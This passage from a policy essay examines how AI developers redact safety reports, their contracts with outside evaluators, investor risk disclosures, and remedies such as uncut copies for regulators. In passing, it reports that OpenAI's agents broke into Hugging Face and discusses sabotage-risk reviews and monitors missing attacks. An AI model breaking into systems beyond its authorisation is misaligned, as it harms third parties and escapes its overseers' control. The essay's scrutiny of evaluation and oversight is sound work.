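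New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law on what developers publish and what they may remove. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The bill the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stricter about cuts and would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol on request, with nothing removed except what federal law required.

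Illinois has adopted the audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). An auditor who reads the uncut documents would be well placed to notice a dishonest cut. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can comply fully with a weak framework that it wrote itself.

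The European Union's code of practice relies much more on a government reader. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. They give their frameworks and a report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They also report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

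The code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note, though it allows exceptions. A signatory's report to the AI Office should include what those evaluators wrote. The code lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within their duties of confidentiality, but those duties come from a contract with the developer, so the contract can limit what they publish.

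European officials should routinely have the uncut report, while California officials see it only if something goes wrong. European officials could order a company to correct a misleading summary. They also have to keep business secrets confidential, so if they read the uncut report and do nothing, the public won't know whether they were satisfied or too busy to act.

None of the American laws covers everything a company might want to hide. According to the broadcaster CNA, a company that finds alarming behaviour while testing a model may have no clear duty to tell the public, unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach or harm to investors or consumers. Contracts between developers and evaluators mainly determine what outsiders learn about such findings.

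### Two promises and a negotiation

Before September 2026, those contracts gave developers considerable control. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) said in a footnote that both sides informally understood this review to be only about confidentiality, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out evaluations without first negotiating stricter terms.

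In September both companies promised outside evaluators more independence. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

On 13 October Reuters reported on the talks that followed. Two people familiar with them said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

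The sources were anonymous, but neither company flatly denied their account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. A company that decides what counts as confidential can still have a lot of control over a report without approving the full text.

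Reuters also saw a contract of the kind the companies already used with some evaluators. It barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in contracts between technology companies and their suppliers, but suppliers aren't usually hired to tell the public whether their customers are dangerous.

Evaluators had meanwhile set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The one-page White House accord offered them little help because it didn't explain how outside reviews should work.

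### The terms they reached

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing what was removed.

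Other evaluators start with less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for people who will handle dangerous material, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to write a first report the company likes.

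OpenAI's agreements of 16 November differ by evaluator. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

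Apollo also may not publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that managers switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, and perhaps protects the engineer too. But it gives the company some control over the evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect.

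Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, criticised the other agreements too. Transluce, another research group, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn little from its work, even if it is useful.

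The table compares the terms of six reviews from 2026.

| Review | What the developer could block or cut | What evaluators could tell readers about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Anything that depended on non-public information, even a conclusion | That OpenAI had this right |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, summer | Parts of the public summary | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |
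| The same two groups on the Hugging Face break-in, August | Non-public information, apart from an agreed description of the work | How much the cuts mattered |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Narrow categories agreed in advance | That it disputes a cut, without revealing the content |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on the cuts |
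| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, and staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm | How the cuts limit its conclusions |

Most of these terms let the evaluator say something about the cuts, but fewer limit the cuts themselves. The November study of Anthropic came out under older and broader terms than those Anthropic had announced three weeks before. McCandlish explained in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that the study had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. So its heavy redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its promise. METR's embedded team doesn't seem to have published a report under the new terms by the end of November, so those terms had not yet been tested.

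### Editing the Hugging Face report

OpenAI first invited METR and Redwood Research for two days to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the work took six days over three visits. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Charnock and colleagues add that the extra visits let them address limitations in earlier versions of their report. OpenAI could have refused those visits, and the public would then have received a worse report, possibly without knowing what was missing.

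OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters. They said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions, which they stood by. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Unusually, they also admitted that they had worried a developer might not invite outsiders after the next serious incident if this report went badly for OpenAI, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

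Many of the changes may have been improvements. A company often knows when an outsider has misunderstood its systems, and a fair tone can make a report more persuasive. But readers can't tell when the tone has been changed, as they can when text has been blacked out. An investigator who changes "a serious failure" to "a limitation" between drafts has removed no information, and no redaction log would record the change.

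Softening a report can be the right choice even for an evaluator who cares only about safety. Suppose each visit to a company prevents 10 units of harm, and a blunter report would prevent 3 more. If the blunter report also lowers the chance of another visit from 90 to 50 per cent, it loses 4 units of prevention on average, so the softer report prevents more harm overall. But the reader wants to know how bad things were, while the evaluator is also trying to protect the chance of another visit.

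If a law gave the evaluator a right to come back, her chance of another visit wouldn't depend on the report's tone, and in this example she would have no reason to soften it. A promise of editorial control wouldn't remove that reason, because METR and Redwood could have had complete control of the text in August and still made the same choices.

### Reading the uncut version

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and decides what to cut from them. METR then reviews the reports, reading more than the public can, and publishes its opinion.

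In the first review, from October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been reliable if a company had tried to game the review. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

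A rule about redactions wouldn't have helped in the May 2026 review, because the section on automated research relied on unpublished evidence but had no specific redactions for METR to judge. METR tried to indicate where its own conclusions drew on unpublished evidence.

Anthropic's August report shows that the wording of a public version can matter as much as what is cut from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions described AI's effect on the speed of the company's research. The public version reported a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two.

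METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. "Not yet 2" is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. This criticism became public in November, about three months after the report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have judged the overall risk correctly without realising how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

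METR's separate study of Anthropic's speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on the same day and had the heavy cuts that McCandlish defended. METR was about as open about the cuts as the terms allowed. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

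METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. When experts could reasonably interpret the evidence differently, readers would want to hear from several of them, but only METR and Anthropic had seen it. Readers would have lost little by trusting METR's summary if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

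A report on several companies needs permission from each of them. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four developers. Each developer then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR gained a comparison that no single company could have supplied. But a cautious company could withhold more than the others, and readers might wrongly take the missing information as a sign that the company is safer or less safe.

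### What companies tell investors

Companies also disclose risks because securities law requires it, and they can face expensive lawsuits if they mislead shareholders. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in autumn 2026, 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus described risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had used 38 pages out of more than 250 to describe its risks.

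Some of these warnings are remarkable in a document meant to sell shares. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misused it or gave it too much autonomy. It also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company listed ordinary business worries too, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power and depending on a few large customers.

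A list of risks mostly describes what could happen, so that investors can't complain later that nobody warned them. Lawyers have a strong incentive to make it long. An investor who read all 93 pages would learn that agents might cause harm without human intervention, but not how many attempts the company's monitor misses. She might learn more about that from a few pages by METR.

Securities law doesn't require companies to disclose an incident unless it matters to investors. An incident can badly hurt a few people without affecting the share price of a very large company.

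Public companies in the United States have to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA. If an AI agent broke into another organisation and did little financial damage, the company responsible might reasonably decide that the incident wasn't material.

The mining companies mentioned at the start had to put specific safety records into their filings, whether or not they thought investors would care. AI developers could similarly report figures such as the number of serious incidents, the share of agent activity their monitors cover, and the share of staged attacks the monitors catch. A company could still define these figures in a flattering way, but that would be harder if an auditor checked them and every developer had to use the same definitions.

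### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

Some critics think that inviting evaluators inside is a mistake, or at least a poor model for the future. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few rich companies, which exposes it to capture, where evaluators come to serve the industry they examine. They fear that embedding evaluators will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. They also fear that it would narrow the subject to what concerns developers of frontier models, such as catastrophic risks, and neglect the harm AI does when employers use it to choose between job applicants.

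Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know that it involves a trade-off. She and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they have an interest in who gets this work, though that doesn't make them wrong.

METR is funded by donors and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it needs the access and free model use that developers give it for its research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three, which had no company involvement, covered Chinese models that anyone can download. So every report on an American company's models had the developer's cooperation.

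There is also evidence against capture. In May METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than any outside group had had before. METR criticised the company again the following month. This suggests at least one developer will tolerate a critic, perhaps because praise from a critic is worth more. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares and under heavy political pressure in those months. The Hugging Face investigators' worry about future invitations also shows that evaluators don't count on such tolerance.

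Other industries have long faced this problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and that bank examiners work permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. To keep reviewers independent, rules in nuclear power, banking and auditing require them to rotate between assignments or wait before taking a job with a company they assessed. AI evaluators could follow similar rules and disclose conflicts of interest, and colleagues who aren't embedded in the company could review their findings.

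Two of these remedies have drawbacks in AI. METR found some of the faults in Anthropic's monitoring only because its tester had learned the details of the company's infrastructure, which a replacement would have to learn from scratch. Review by colleagues conflicts with secrecy. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for colleagues to notice if the team starts to think like its hosts.

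Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners are public officials with a legal right to be in the bank, and the bank can't remove them for writing something critical. But much of what they write is confidential, so the example of banking supports keeping regulators well informed more than it supports keeping the public well informed.

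### Five remedies

The proposals for keeping cuts honest deal with different ways of being dishonest.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has the final say over the text | The developer deletes an unfavourable finding | The evaluator softens it to be invited back |
| Marked cuts, with a statement of whether they matter | An incomplete argument looks complete | Readers still can't check the evidence |
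| Uncut copies for a regulator | The developer gives a false reason for a cut | The copy leaks, or the regulator ignores it |
| Independent funding | The evaluator fears losing a fee | The evaluator fears losing access |
| Legal rights and protection | The developer retaliates or bars the evaluator | The law comes late or covers the wrong people |

The first two need only a contract, and versions of both already exist. The other three probably need a government.

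Funding has attracted a lot of attention because Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better. That would help a firm that depends on fees. It would change less for METR, because METR takes no fee and Anthropic could still end its staff's access. An evaluator with guaranteed funding but no guaranteed access might have nothing to examine.

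Legal protection mainly covers employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, but an embedded evaluator works for someone other than the developer. A law could extend the same protection to her and make a contract unenforceable if it stopped her from telling a regulator about an urgent danger. The developer could still take legal action if she gave its trade secrets to a rival.

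New rules are starting to define who may call themselves independent evaluators, but are moving more slowly on which companies must give them access. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, under which the state will designate qualified evaluators, but no company has to use one. Connecticut has a trial scheme for up to five such organisations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would go much further by requiring evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department to assess large frontier developers every six months. If it became law, a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could perhaps choose a different evaluator next time, but would still have to be assessed.

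Uncut copies for a regulator may be the cheapest way to discourage dishonest cuts, because the regulator doesn't have to read everything. The dishonest company in the earlier example made 40 cuts, 10 of which it couldn't have justified. If an official picked 5 of the 40 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the bad ones would be:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36) ≈ 78 per cent

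A government official would need technical knowledge to recognise a cut that should not have been made, and few governments have that knowledge. The official might need to ask an outside evaluator, preferably one who doesn't need the company's permission to return for later evaluations.
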